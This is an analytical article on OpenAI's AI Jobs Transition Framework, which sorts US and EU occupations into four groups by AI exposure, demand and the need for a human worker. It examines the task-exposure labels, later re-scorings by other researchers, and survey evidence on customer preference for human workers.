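# OpenAI's AI Jobs Transition Framework: how it sorts US and European occupations, and how far the results can be trusted

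## What OpenAI published and what it is for

The AI Jobs Transition Framework sorts occupations by how artificial intelligence (AI) may affect them over the next few years. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published it for the United States in April 2026 and extended it to the European Union in June. The US version covers 921 occupations with about 148 million jobs and divides them into four groups: 18% of the jobs are at high automation risk, 24% will reorganize, 12% will grow with AI, and 46% face less immediate change.

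Alex Martin Richmond of OpenAI's economic research team wrote the US report, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), and Ronnie Chatterji, the company's chief economist, wrote the foreword. Richmond argues that the usual ranking of jobs, by how much of the work AI could technically do, is too blunt to show which jobs will change first. Chatterji warns that because AI improves fast while businesses and labor markets adapt slowly, people can easily overstate the disruption of the next year or two and just as easily understate what comes after. Chatterji hopes the framework will help workers, firms and governments plan with both mistakes in mind.

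Axios published the first press account, *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom*, on 16 April 2026. OpenAI followed with a short web version, *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), on 25 April. It released the European report, Richmond's *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (2026), on 29 June, to coincide with Chatterji's visit to Brussels and a European Central Bank summit. The report keeps the outline of the method but makes new estimates for European occupations. OpenAI also published a web summary of it, *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* (2026).

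OpenAI filed both web articles under "Global Affairs" rather than "Research", and the US report refers readers to the company's own proposals for industrial policy. The work is therefore partly a policy document, from a company with a large stake in how governments think about AI and jobs. That is a good reason to want to see the evidence behind the numbers, but not to dismiss them.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

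The framework treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, as labor economists have done for more than twenty years. A new technology can take over some of the tasks and leave the others alone. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) traces the approach to Autor, Levy and Murnane, who used it in 2003 to study how computers had changed different occupations. Acemoglu and Restrepo added in 2019 that technology creates new tasks, some of which people do better than machines.

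Using the idea requires a list of tasks for every occupation. For the United States, that list comes from O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. Each O\*NET entry has a title, a short description and a set of statements about the tasks people in the occupation do. The database also groups this work at coarser levels, from "detailed work activities" to "intermediate work activities" to a handful of very broad elements. A task statement can be specific to one occupation, while an intermediate activity appears in many. O\*NET is also revised over time, and its *What's New?* page has a February 2026 entry on updates to 886 occupations.

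A task is "exposed" if a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could speed it up greatly, either directly or with additional software around it. Richmond takes the judgments about which tasks are exposed from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, which OpenAI researchers coauthored. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the percentage of its workers' task time spent on exposed tasks.

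Teaching can help test whether high exposure means that a job will shrink, because AI can already write lesson plans. In an invented example, a teacher works 40 hours a week, including 8 hours planning lessons and 6 marking. If only those two tasks count as exposed, exposure is 14/40, or 35%. If AI halves the time they take, the same week of teaching takes 33 hours.

Several things could happen next, and the 35% does not help predict which. The teacher could spend the seven hours on better lessons or on struggling pupils, and the school would employ as many teachers as before. Or the school could have its teachers take extra classes in those hours. It would then need up to 17.5% fewer teachers for the same timetable, but still one in every classroom, because someone has to look after the 25 children. Someone who writes lesson materials for a publisher does much the same task without a classroom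 to look after, so the publisher could in principle manage with very few writers, unless the materials became so cheap that schools ordered several times as many.

Exposure roughly bounds the hours of work that AI could affect. The effect on employment depends on what else the job needs a person for, and on whether customers want more of the product when it costs less. Richmond argues that even a job with only moderate exposure can come under pressure if the exposed tasks are central to it, people care little whether a human does them, and a lower price brings in little new demand. Some administrative jobs fit that description better than their exposure ranking would suggest.

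### Three questions and four groups

Richmond turns this reasoning into a flowchart with three yes-or-no questions.

1. Can AI do a large part of the work? If not, the occupation goes into the group with less immediate change.
2. Is AI likely to reduce the number of workers needed, after allowing for the extra demand that lower costs may bring? If not, the occupation goes into the group that grows with AI.
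3. Could the work go on with much less human involvement? If not, because the law, the physical nature of the work or the customer's trust keeps a person at the center, the occupation is one that will reorganize. If so, it is at high automation risk.

The framework considers demand before the need for a person, so it can classify an occupation as growing even if Richmond finds no strong reason for a human to do it. In the EU report, for example, travel agents' work has no physical, regulatory or relational requirement for a person, but Richmond estimates that people would buy much more travel planning if it were cheaper. The classification of such an occupation depends on the estimate of demand, which comes from a language model, not from market data.

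The table gives the US shares. The job counts are the shares multiplied by the 147.9 million jobs in the flowchart, and the examples come from OpenAI's web article.

| Group | Share of US jobs | Jobs (millions, approx.) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 27 | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 35 | Lawyers, accountants, software developers, teachers |
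| Grow with AI | 12% | 18 | Tutors, mental-health counselors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 | Electricians, plumbers, roofers, many food-service workers |

The name "will reorganize" sounds milder than the group's definition. People remain necessary for key tasks in these occupations, but Richmond says employment may decline. A lawyer still has to answer for the case, but if each lawyer can handle far more cases and lower fees bring in few new clients, there will be work for fewer lawyers. Adding this group's 24% of US jobs to the 18% that leads most summaries gives 42%, or some 62 million jobs, in occupations where the method points toward less demand for labor. The 18% covers only those occupations that also have no strong requirement for a human worker.

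Axios lists software developers among the jobs that could expand and teachers among those with the least immediate change, but OpenAI puts both in the group that will reorganize. The web article offers them only as "plausible examples", so they may be illustrations rather than results. The flowchart allows either placement. Demand for teachers hardly responds to price and a person clearly has to be in the room, so their group depends on whether enough of their time counts as exposed. The developers' group depends on whether cheaper software creates enough extra work. Richmond counts developers among the occupations whose demand responds most strongly to price, which fits the Axios placement better.

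The totals are also slightly inconsistent. Richmond's text gives 153.7 million jobs, or 99.7% of US employment, but the flowchart a page later gives 147.9 million, which would be about 96%. The web article gives about 148 million in its text and 152 million in its picture. These differences don't change the broad proportions, but they make it harder to tell exactly which jobs the percentages are based on.

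Besides the three sorting questions, Richmond asks a fourth, which is whether people are already using AI for these tasks. Richmond matches work-related ChatGPT messages from the second half of 2025 to O\*NET tasks and compares use across the four groups. Use is about three times as heavy in the high-risk group as in jobs under less immediate pressure. This comparison is meant as a check on the groups, and the flowchart has no branch for it. However, one passage in the report's appendix lists observed use among the measures that go into the sorting. If use did help form the groups, it is a weaker test of them.

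### A map, according to OpenAI

OpenAI describes the result as a map of where pressure on the labor market may show up first, and uses the term "planning map" in the European version. It intends governments to use the map to watch the high-risk occupations most closely and to prepare different kinds of help for different groups. OpenAI stresses that the groups are "not job-loss forecasts". The 18% does not mean that 18% of jobs will disappear, and OpenAI has not attached a number of layoffs or a date to it.

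The disclaimer is partly fair. The flowchart doesn't estimate how quickly firms will adopt AI, and without that estimate nobody can turn "AI could do this work" into a count of lost jobs in a given year. But a map of where pressure will appear first is still a prediction, and names such as "will reorganize" and "grow with AI" are hard to read as anything else. This weaker prediction would be wrong if, over the next few years, employment did not fall in the high-risk occupations but did fall among electricians and roofers because of AI.

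### What is public

The US report has three short appendices on method. In the first, Richmond promises a further technical appendix with more detail and with tests of how much the results change when the assumptions change. OpenAI does not appear to have released it as of early December 2026. There also seems to be no public file showing which group each of the 921 occupations is in, and no revised edition of the framework. In late November, the web article still had its April date and linked to the same report.

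OpenAI has since published several related studies, but none of them sorts the 921 occupations again. In July, Chin and Richmond studied people who use ChatGPT for tasks from other occupations, such as a salesperson who analyzes a customer data set without waiting for an analyst. They found that 43.5% of occupation-specific messages involved such tasks. This complicates the framework, which assigns each occupation a fixed list of tasks, and Chin and Richmond warn that measures built on existing job descriptions will drift away from how people work. A sequel, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), came out on 16 September. On 10 November, OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelance jobs.

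The European report discloses more of its rules, including the cutoff for exposure. Richmond calls the result a "reproducible European benchmark" and says reproducing it would require the exact prompts, the language model version, the dates of the runs and a record of the individual responses, all kept with the results for each occupation. The report's sources include the European list of occupations and the table that links it to O\*NET, but no prompts or results by occupation. An outsider can therefore follow the reasoning and repeat parts of it with another model, but cannot look up how librarians, for example, were classified or find out why.

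A large body of data on ChatGPT use is public, however. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released figures for 165 of O\*NET's intermediate work activities in nearly 100 countries, which it announced in *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). The figures are part of *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, including Richmond (2026), and anyone can reuse the data with attribution. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the sample leaves out company accounts and the coding product Codex, and so probably understates business and technical use.

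These figures are probably not detailed enough to rebuild the framework's check against actual use. OpenAI's guide to the first version of the collection lists sixteen files, and the finest breakdown of work in any of them is by intermediate activity, with rare activities grouped together to protect privacy. Richmond worked with individual tasks. The difference is serious because people in many occupations can share the same activity. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the most common activity, making decisions and solving problems, accounted for 21.6% of US work requests in the first quarter of 2026. Managers, nurses and mechanics all make decisions, and the public figures don't show which of them made a request.

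## Scoring which tasks AI can do

Richmond's first question, whether AI can do a large part of an occupation's work, relies on labels that are more than three years old. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues labeled each of the 19,265 tasks then in O\*NET by whether a language model could greatly speed it up. *Science* published a version in 2024.

### The rubric

Whoever labels a task has to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. Could the model cut the time for the task by at least half, with a result just as good? "Just as good" means that the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. There are four possible labels:

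- E0: the model can't halve the time, or the task needs a lot of personal contact.
- E1: the model can halve the time on its own. Typical cases are writing and editing text or code, translating, and summarizing a document of medium length.
- E2: the model alone may not be enough, but it is "easy to imagine" software on top of it that would be. Examples include a tool that searches a company's records, or one that grades a stack of essays against a teacher's criteria.
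- E3: the model would also need to read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues merge this label with E2 in all their analyses, and "E2" below includes it.

The imagined model had two limits that now look dated. It could take in only 2,000 words at a time, and it had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. Summarizing a long report was an E2 task in 2023 because someone would first have to write software to handle the length.

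The rubric defines E2 generously. Its examples include negotiating a contract, because each side could write down its view and let the model resolve the dispute, although many people would have to agree to work that way. They also include prescribing allergy medicine, even though a doctor still has to make the final decision. Richmond uses a separate measure, human necessity, to account for whether the law or the customer would accept such an arrangement.

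Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because it was easy to apply, and partly because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates. Under this threshold, a task that AI makes 40% faster is scored E0, the same as one it can't help with at all.

### Who did the labeling

"GPTs are GPTs" uses two sets of task labels, one from people and one from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its authors did some of the human labeling themselves, and contractors who had previously reviewed model outputs for OpenAI did much of the rest. The contractors knew what language models could do, but "GPTs are GPTs" warns that their narrow range of occupations may have biased their judgments of unfamiliar work.

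The human labelers also worked mainly with O\*NET's detailed work activities, often without knowing the occupation. "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks at a window and an online merchant who emails confirmations. GPT-4 labeled each task together with its occupation, which avoids this ambiguity.

People and GPT-4 chose the same label for 65.6% of tasks, and they agreed 82.1% of the time on the simpler question of whether a task was exposed at all. When the researchers slightly reworded GPT-4's instructions, it gave the same label only 76.0% of the time. So it was already hard in 2023 to separate tasks the model could do from tasks it could do with more software.

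### From tasks to an occupation

This example shows how labels become a score for a lawyer with five tasks and a 40-hour week. The hours are invented. GPT-4 assigned the labels for briefs and court appearances in 2023, and the other three follow the rubric's wording.

| Task | Hours | 2023 label |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and edit letters | 6 | E1 |
| Prepare briefs and file appeals | 12 | E2 |
| Search the firm's past cases | 6 | E2 |
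| Present cases to judges and juries | 8 | E2 |
| Meet clients in person | 8 | E0 |

An E1 task counts in full and an E0 task counts for nothing. An E2 task gets some credit between 0 and 1, which we can call *d*:

exposure = share of time on E1 tasks + *d* × share of time on E2 tasks

The lawyer spends 6 of 40 hours on E1 work and 26 on E2 work. For the same lawyer and the same AI, the exposure score depends on how much credit E2 work gets. With no credit, exposure is 6/40, or 15%. With half credit it is (6 + 13)/40, or 47.5%, and with full credit it is 32/40, or 80%.

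The weights matter too, though less. Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that O\*NET marks as "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones, rather than weighting tasks by hours. If all five of the lawyer's tasks were core, each would count for a fifth, and the three scores would be 20%, 50% and 80%. This kind of weighting can be misleading when one activity dominates a job. The researchers noticed that barbers scored fairly high on exposure, presumably because a few office chores counted about as much as cutting hair. Richmond's weighting by task time should help, but the US report doesn't give the source of the time estimates.

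### How much credit for extra software

Eloundou and colleagues reported results for all three levels of credit but mostly used half credit, because someone would still have to build and pay for the extra software. Their best-known result, that 19% of US workers were in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed, is based on half credit.

Richmond appears to use full credit. The US report counts a task as exposed if a model could affect it "either with additional tools or directly", with no discount for the tools. The published averages fit that reading. Theoretical exposure is 90.0% for jobs at high automation risk, 67.1% for those that will reorganize, 72.4% for those that grow with AI and 27.4% for those with less immediate change. Weighting these by each group's share of jobs gives

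0.18 × 90.0 + 0.24 × 67.1 + 0.12 × 72.4 + 0.46 × 27.4 ≈ 53.6%.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used GPT-4's 2023 labels to calculate the average for US workers at each level of credit. The averages were 14.6% with no credit, 35.2% with half and 55.7% with full. Richmond's 53.6% is close to the full-credit average, and different weights or employment figures could easily explain the gap. An average of 90% for 27 million jobs would also be very hard to reach at half credit, where three-quarters of occupations scored 50% or less even in GPT-4's labels.

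Richmond doesn't say whether the framework uses the human labels or GPT-4's. The report mentions that court reporters rank in the top five "in some measures", and in the 2023 paper they appear in the top five only in lists made from GPT-4's labels. This is weak evidence that the framework uses GPT-4's labels.

The choice of credit greatly changes how many people count as exposed. Mouchel and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 under the 2023 labels. They found 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit, or from about 4% to 57% of the workers in their data. The framework's figure of 46% of jobs with less immediate change therefore also depends on full credit. With half credit, many more occupations would fail the first question, unless Richmond also lowered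 the cutoff for a "large part" of the work.

The best level depends on what the score is for. Tasks that need missing software should get little credit if the score is meant to show what a worker can do with a chatbot today, and more if it is meant for planning the next few years and firms are likely to buy or build the software in that time. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the choice. That seems a little too strong for labels from 2023, since one can at least check how much of the software imagined in GPT-4's labels has since become available.

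### The MIT index

The MIT index, from November 2026, is in part such a check. Seven AI models whose weights anyone can download labeled each of 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The instructions describe a 2026 system that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software with the worker's login. It has no custom connection to a company's internal systems, so a task that needs one is still E2.

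For each pair, the models also received up to five passages from news and research, plus survey data on working conditions, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion. They had to split the task into two to five steps and label it by the steps that take up most of the time. The researchers then averaged the seven answers. They also ran the models without the passages and survey data to see how much difference these made.

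The largest change is in E2, the label for tasks that AI could speed up only if new software were written. GPT-4 gave this label to 41.4% of tasks, while the seven newer models gave it to only 12% to 24%. Six of the seven also used E1, the label for tasks that AI can speed up today, more often than GPT-4 had.

This affects the lawyer as well. The final index gives preparing briefs a score of 1.00 and presenting cases to a jury a score of 0.00, where GPT-4 had labeled both E2. If the other three labels stay as they were, the lawyer's exposure is 45% with no credit, 52.5% with half and 60% with full. The three scores are much closer together than before, and something similar happens in the national totals:

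| Credit for E2 tasks | 2023 labels | MIT index, plain average | MIT index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

*US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5, as calculated by Mouchel and colleagues.*

Some occupations' scores change a lot between the 2023 labels and the calibrated index. At half credit, paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. General pediatricians scored 0.48 under the old labels but get only 0.05 in the index, and court reporters fall to 0.21 after scoring 0.96. Richmond uses court reporters as an example of a highly exposed job that stays human because the law requires a person to certify the transcript. But if the lower score is right, they might not pass the flowchart's first question, and the certification rule wouldn't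 affect which group they fall into.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the calibrated numbers, and Mouchel and colleagues give most of them. They calibrated the numbers by weighting the seven models so that the combined score came as close as possible to a measure of what people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. But 92% of the tasks in that measure have a value of zero. The easiest way to match so many zeros is to favor the model that gives the lowest scores, and that model, Alibaba's Qwen3, got just over half of the total weight.

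Calibration also makes the scores reflect the habits of Claude's users, who do a lot of well-paid office work. In the lowest-paid fifth of workers, average exposure falls from 0.177 under the 2023 labels to 0.086, while in the highest-paid fifth it only falls from 0.498 to 0.418. The index also rates 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use as E0, including documenting patients' medical histories, a task of critical care nurses. Some of these ratings may be right, because people can use AI for a task without halving the time it takes, but a quarter is a lot. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the plain average to anyone who wants to know what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

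The plain average also has weaknesses. The seven models are small and judged what much larger systems can do, which may make them too cautious. Nobody with experience of the occupations checked the labels. The results also depend heavily on the background material. Without it, the plain average at half credit puts 69.0 million workers above 0.5 instead of 39.0 million.

The ranking of occupations is steadier. At half credit or more, the rank correlation between the calibrated index and the 2023 scores is 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. It falls to 0.54 when only E1 tasks count. A list of the most exposed occupations is therefore more trustworthy than a count of exposed workers. But the framework depends on something closer to a count, because it has to place each occupation above or below a cutoff.

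### Using 2023 labels in 2026

In *AI Exposure Scores* (June 2026), Lund, Euyang and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of another AI company, criticized how researchers and governments keep reusing the 2023 labels. They say the scores are fixed and reflect one model, one American list of tasks and one moment, and they note that Eloundou and colleagues stated these limits themselves. People who build on the scores often leave them out.

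Lund and colleagues show AI's progress since then with an index of model performance from the research group Epoch AI. The best models now score 26% higher on it than GPT-4 did. The index combines tests of knowledge and reasoning, and nobody has worked out how its points translate into hours of work, so the higher score doesn't mean AI can do 26% more tasks.

The task list has changed too, with twelve updates to O\*NET since 2023. Lund and colleagues also object that the list has no separate category for the data workers who help to train AI, and that a list of separate tasks misses much of the judgment and personal trust a job depends on.

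AI has improved so much that the old labels understate exposure for some tasks. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), an earlier paper by the MIT team, notes that AI systems can now browse the web and use other software, which turns some E2 tasks into E1. This doesn't change Richmond's scores, because E1 and E2 tasks count the same at full credit. The scores change only when a task moves into or out of E0.

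Here the MIT data suggest the opposite. Of 18,203 matched pairs, the 2023 labels class 10,167 as exposed, or 56%. The calibrated index moves 3,684 of these to E0 and moves only 170 out, leaving 37% exposed. GPT-4 had rated software as able to halve the time for tasks like inspecting a building site or negotiating with a union. The newer models, which were given recent evidence, mostly rated such tasks differently. The calibrated index is conservative, so 37% is probably too low, but this evidence still suggests that the old labels make Richmond's exposure scores too high, if anything. That applies to language models; robots could change how exposed physical work is.

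The old rubric can be rerun with a new model, but the scores depend heavily on which model is used. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 to score the same tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement on labels was as low as 57%. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that accountants came out as highly exposed with Claude and much less exposed with Gemini. The choice of model could also change conclusions about the economy. In one analysis of US counties, the estimated effect of exposure went from clearly negative to slightly positive, though the positive estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

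AI raters don't always disagree this much. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had three newer models score nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks for how easily developers could train AI to do them. The models rated each task from 1 to 10 on eight specific features, such as whether someone can check the result. The average scores were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, and the rankings of occupations were almost identical. Perhaps concrete questions like these are easier to answer consistently than the question of whether one can "imagine" helpful software.

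Different models' scores can also agree with each other and still be too high or too low overall. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their occupations. Workers found most of the sampled responses acceptable in 68.7% of 307 occupations, while Claude Opus, one of the AI judges, did so in 0.3%.

The 2023 labels are a decent choice for a fixed benchmark because they are public, other researchers know their faults, and they don't change when a company releases a new model. Richmond plans to track how much of the exposed work shows up in ChatGPT use over time. If the labels changed with each new model, nobody could tell whether people were using AI for more of their work or the definition of exposed work had changed. Lund and colleagues also accept the scores as a starting point, provided people combine them with newer evidence.

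A fixed benchmark is much less suitable for deciding which group an occupation belongs to now. For that, OpenAI could publish new labels alongside the old ones, as Mouchel and colleagues plan to do with dated releases of their index. It could then show which of the 921 occupations change groups under each set of labels and at each level of credit. The technical appendix that Richmond has promised would be a good place for this comparison.

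## Judging where a person must do the work

Richmond's measure of human necessity records whether an occupation needs a person and why. An exposure score can't show, for example, whether a court would accept an uncertified transcript or whether parents would leave a class of seven-year-olds with a chatbot. The last branch of the flowchart uses Richmond's measure to separate jobs that will reorganize from jobs at high automation risk.

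Richmond calls human necessity the opposite side of the coin from exposure, but an exposure score can be a poor guide to whether a person must do the work. Software developers have two O\*NET tasks that score as less exposed, training users and meeting with management, and Richmond notes that AI can now do both in some formats. Legal work has high exposure scores, but regulation bars AI from doing many parts of it.

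### Three kinds of necessity

The US report gives three reasons why an occupation may need a person:

- Physical necessity: the job requires action in the real world, such as in-person care or inspecting a site. Plumbers and physical therapists are examples.
- Regulatory and accountability necessity: a licensed person has to make or approve decisions, or someone has to take responsibility for the result. Judges and lawyers are examples.
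- Relational necessity: the value of the service depends on trust, care, persuasion, teaching or human connection. Teachers are an example.

Each occupation gets only one label. If several fit, physical necessity takes priority, then regulatory or accountability, then relational. In the EU report, Richmond applies the same order to midwives. They carry professional responsibility and build relationships with patients, but they count as physical because they have to deliver the care in person. Occupations that fit none of the three labels go into a residual category.

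The US report doesn't apply its own priority rule to nurses. It describes physical and accountability necessity as central to nursing, but on the next page lists nurses as an example of a relational occupation. Under the rule they should be classed as physical, as they are in the EU report. Teachers are a milder case. Richmond writes that they have to be physically in the classroom, but both reports label them relational, perhaps because being in a room isn't quite "physical action".

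These slips probably don't move any occupation to another group, since the flowchart depends only on whether necessity is strong. The kind of necessity matters more for working out what could remove it. For example, a legislature can repeal a licensing rule, but changing the law wouldn't remove the need to turn a patient over in bed.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, assigned the categories. An appendix describes the process as applying "structured rules" to occupational titles and descriptions, which is consistent with the model's role if the rules were part of its instructions. Titles and descriptions contain little about licensing law, so most of that knowledge had to come from the model or from whoever wrote the rules. It is unclear whether the ratings are valid, as with the demand estimates.

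Some of the results look fragile. Axios gives human resources specialists as an example of a job that stays human-led but could still shrink. Employment agents do overlapping work, yet the EU report identifies no need for a person in their job and places them under "greater automation pressure", even though they negotiate, advise on compliance and make decisions that can affect people's pay and rights at work. The two jobs may really differ, but a small change in how one is described could plausibly also lead to different results.

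### When customers just prefer a person

Richmond uses a strict definition of human necessity, which doesn't count a customer's mere preference for dealing with a person, though a broader definition would. The difference matters most for customer service representatives. Richmond thinks AI may already be able to do nearly all the tasks of a representative who works remotely. He acknowledges that many people would still rather talk to a human, but under the strict definition that preference doesn't protect the job.

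OpenAI's web article makes this choice unclear. It lists customers' preference for human interaction among the reasons people may remain essential, so anyone who reads only the article would assume the measure counts that preference.

A relational need is also hard to separate from a preference. Richmond concedes that relational necessity rests largely on what people prefer today. The definition includes persuasion, but telemarketers, who persuade people for a living, are one of OpenAI's examples of high automation risk. The appendix narrows the relational part of the strict version to "live care and teaching", which would explain the telemarketers' classification but drops most of the original definition.

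There is a decent argument for being strict about which jobs count as needing a person. Customers who say they prefer a person may not be willing to pay for one. In a call center, the company decides whether a person answers the phone, and few people will change banks over that decision.

Workers see customer preference as a much bigger obstacle. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, surveyed 20,262 US workers in March and April 2025 and reported the results in *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*. It asked them whether real-world barriers would still prevent automation if a technology could do their whole job on its own. From the answers, SHRM estimates that 63.3% of US jobs have at least one such barrier. Client preferences are a barrier in 73.6% of those jobs, legal or regulatory requirements in 41.5% and cost in 36.4%.

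Multiplying these figures implies that client preference is a barrier in about 47% of all US jobs, and law or regulation in about 26%. So the strict version leaves out the barrier workers mention most. SHRM's *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment* (2026) puts the share of jobs with any barrier at 60.4%, and according to SHRM's announcement of 18 June 2026, client preferences are still the most common kind.

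These numbers probably overstate real protection, because people have a motive to believe that customers would miss them. The answers also vary too little between jobs to be much use for sorting occupations. In 2025, the share with a barrier ranged only from 57.4% in food preparation and serving to 70.6% among health care practitioners, and it was above half in nearly every occupation. Part of this similarity comes from the method, because SHRM had too few answers for many occupations and filled in the estimates with answers from similar ones.

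Richmond hasn't published results for the broader version. Under the flowchart, though, it could only move occupations from high automation risk to the group that will reorganize. The 18% would shrink and the 24% would grow, leaving their total at 42%.

### Needing a person is not needing as many

Court reporting shows that a legal requirement for human work may protect few jobs. According to Richmond, most jurisdictions still require a person to certify each transcript. Suppose a reporter now spends six hours in a hearing and two hours finishing the transcript. If software recorded and transcribed the hearing, and the law required only that a person check and certify the transcript, the reporter's work might take two hours. One reporter could then cover four hearings a day instead of one. A person would still sign every transcript, but the court would need only a quarter as many reporters,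 since cheaper transcripts would hardly lead to more hearings.

Lawyers have more work that only they can do, but the arithmetic is similar. In an invented firm with ten lawyers, each case needs 18 hours of research and drafting and 12 hours of advising the client, negotiating and appearing in court. If AI cuts research and drafting to 6 hours, the total falls from 30 hours to 18, and six lawyers can handle what ten did before. The firm would need two-thirds more cases to keep all ten busy.

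Nursing is different because most of the working day requires a person. If a nurse spends 3 hours of a 12-hour shift on records and AI halves that time, the hospital saves 1.5 hours per shift. It could then manage with at most 12.5% fewer nurses, but it couldn't cut any if it has to keep a fixed number of nurses per patient. Teaching is similar because every class needs an adult.

Rules can also directly set how many people a job requires. SHRM points out that modern airliners typically fly with very little input from their pilots, yet nobody has seriously tried to remove pilots from the cockpit. The law wouldn't allow it, and many passengers would refuse to board. Automating more of the flight therefore does little to reduce the number of pilots an airline needs.

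A required signature, a required presence and a required staffing level have very different effects on employment, but the three categories don't separate them. For example, court reporters and judges could both count as regulatory. A more useful measure would estimate how many hours of human work each case, patient or class still needs once AI does the rest. Richmond also raises the possibility that AI may let less experienced workers solve harder problems in the field. That could change who gets hired, even for jobs that AI can't do, and the change wouldn't show up in headcounts.

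### How long the need may last

Richmond presents all three kinds of necessity as facts about the near term. Licensing rules seem fairly likely to last a few years, because changing them takes legislation or court decisions and the licensed professions have an interest in keeping them. But if only *most* jurisdictions require a person to certify transcripts, some don't, and a single national label can't show that difference. Advances in robotics could weaken physical necessity.

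Preferences may be the least stable of the three. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations for an October 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle* (summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*). Participants rated each occupation in their sample twice, first with current AI in mind and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than a person and for less money. The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper AI.

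Most of the resistance was therefore about performance, and people expected to drop it if AI got good enough. But they rejected AI clergy, childcare workers and therapists on moral grounds, however well the AI performed. According to Search Engine Journal, about 12% of occupations met moral resistance this strong. Childcare and therapy fit Richmond's relational category well, so the findings support keeping a category for care. They also give some support to the strict version, because many preferences for a human may fade as the service improves.

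They fit less well with SHRM's results. SHRM also asked workers to imagine technology that could do the whole job, and they still expected their clients to object. Workers may overestimate their clients' loyalty, or members of the public may find it easy to approve of automating jobs whose services they don't use.

The survey is better for broad patterns than for individual jobs, because only about 25 people on average rated each occupation (23,570 ratings in total, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*, 2026). People's survey answers may also differ from what they would accept for their own child or their own divorce.

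Other evidence suggests that some objections will last. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports research in which most American opponents of AI said their views wouldn't change even if AI proved safe and beneficial. That finding covers only opponents, while Friis and Riley surveyed the public as a whole, so both results can be true. A determined minority could still keep some human services in business, but it would support far fewer jobs than if everyone shared its preference.

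### The IMF's complementarity measure

Before OpenAI, *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also adjusted exposure scores for the need for people. It took an existing index, which compares what AI can do with the abilities each occupation uses, and reduced the scores according to "complementarity", meaning how likely AI is to support workers in an occupation rather than replace them.

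The complementarity score, θ, comes from O\*NET data on working conditions. It is the average of six components:

- communication: face-to-face discussions and public speaking
- responsibility for other people's results and for their health
- physical conditions: outdoor work and closeness to others
- criticality: how serious errors are, and how often and how freely the worker makes decisions
- routine: how little of the job is already automated or rigidly structured
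- skills: how much education and training the job needs

The first four roughly cover Richmond's three kinds of necessity, though none records whether the law requires a license. The last two don't measure necessity. Pizzinelli and colleagues argue that AI skills are easier to add to a job's training when that training is already long, but a long education doesn't by itself mean a client must hire a person.

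The adjustment is

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − *w* × (θ − θ_min)),

where θ_min is the lowest complementarity score of any occupation. The weight *w* is 1 in the main results and can fall toward 0 as society becomes more willing to let AI work unsupervised or as supporting technology improves. The table shows how much of its original exposure an occupation keeps.

| Occupation | θ | Exposure kept, *w* = 1 | Exposure kept, *w* = 0.5 |
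|---|---|---|---|
| Hand cutters and trimmers (lowest θ) | 0.31 | 100% | 100% |
| Median occupation | 0.58 | 73% | 86.5% |
| Oral and maxillofacial surgeons (highest θ) | 0.78 | 53% | 76.5% |

This score has advantages over OpenAI's version because anyone can recalculate it from public data and it measures necessity as a matter of degree, which can weaken over time. But the researchers chose the working conditions by their own judgment, and an average can hide a decisive requirement. For example, a job could score lower because it involves little public speaking, even if the law requires a person to do it.

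The adjustment separates lawyers from telemarketers, who have similar exposure but very different complementarity. It lowers the scores of managers and professionals and leaves clerical workers with the highest adjusted exposure. In the United States, 29.7% of workers were in occupations with above-median exposure and below-median complementarity. That share isn't comparable with OpenAI's 18%, because the IMF cutoffs only rank occupations against one another and the measure doesn't account for growing demand.

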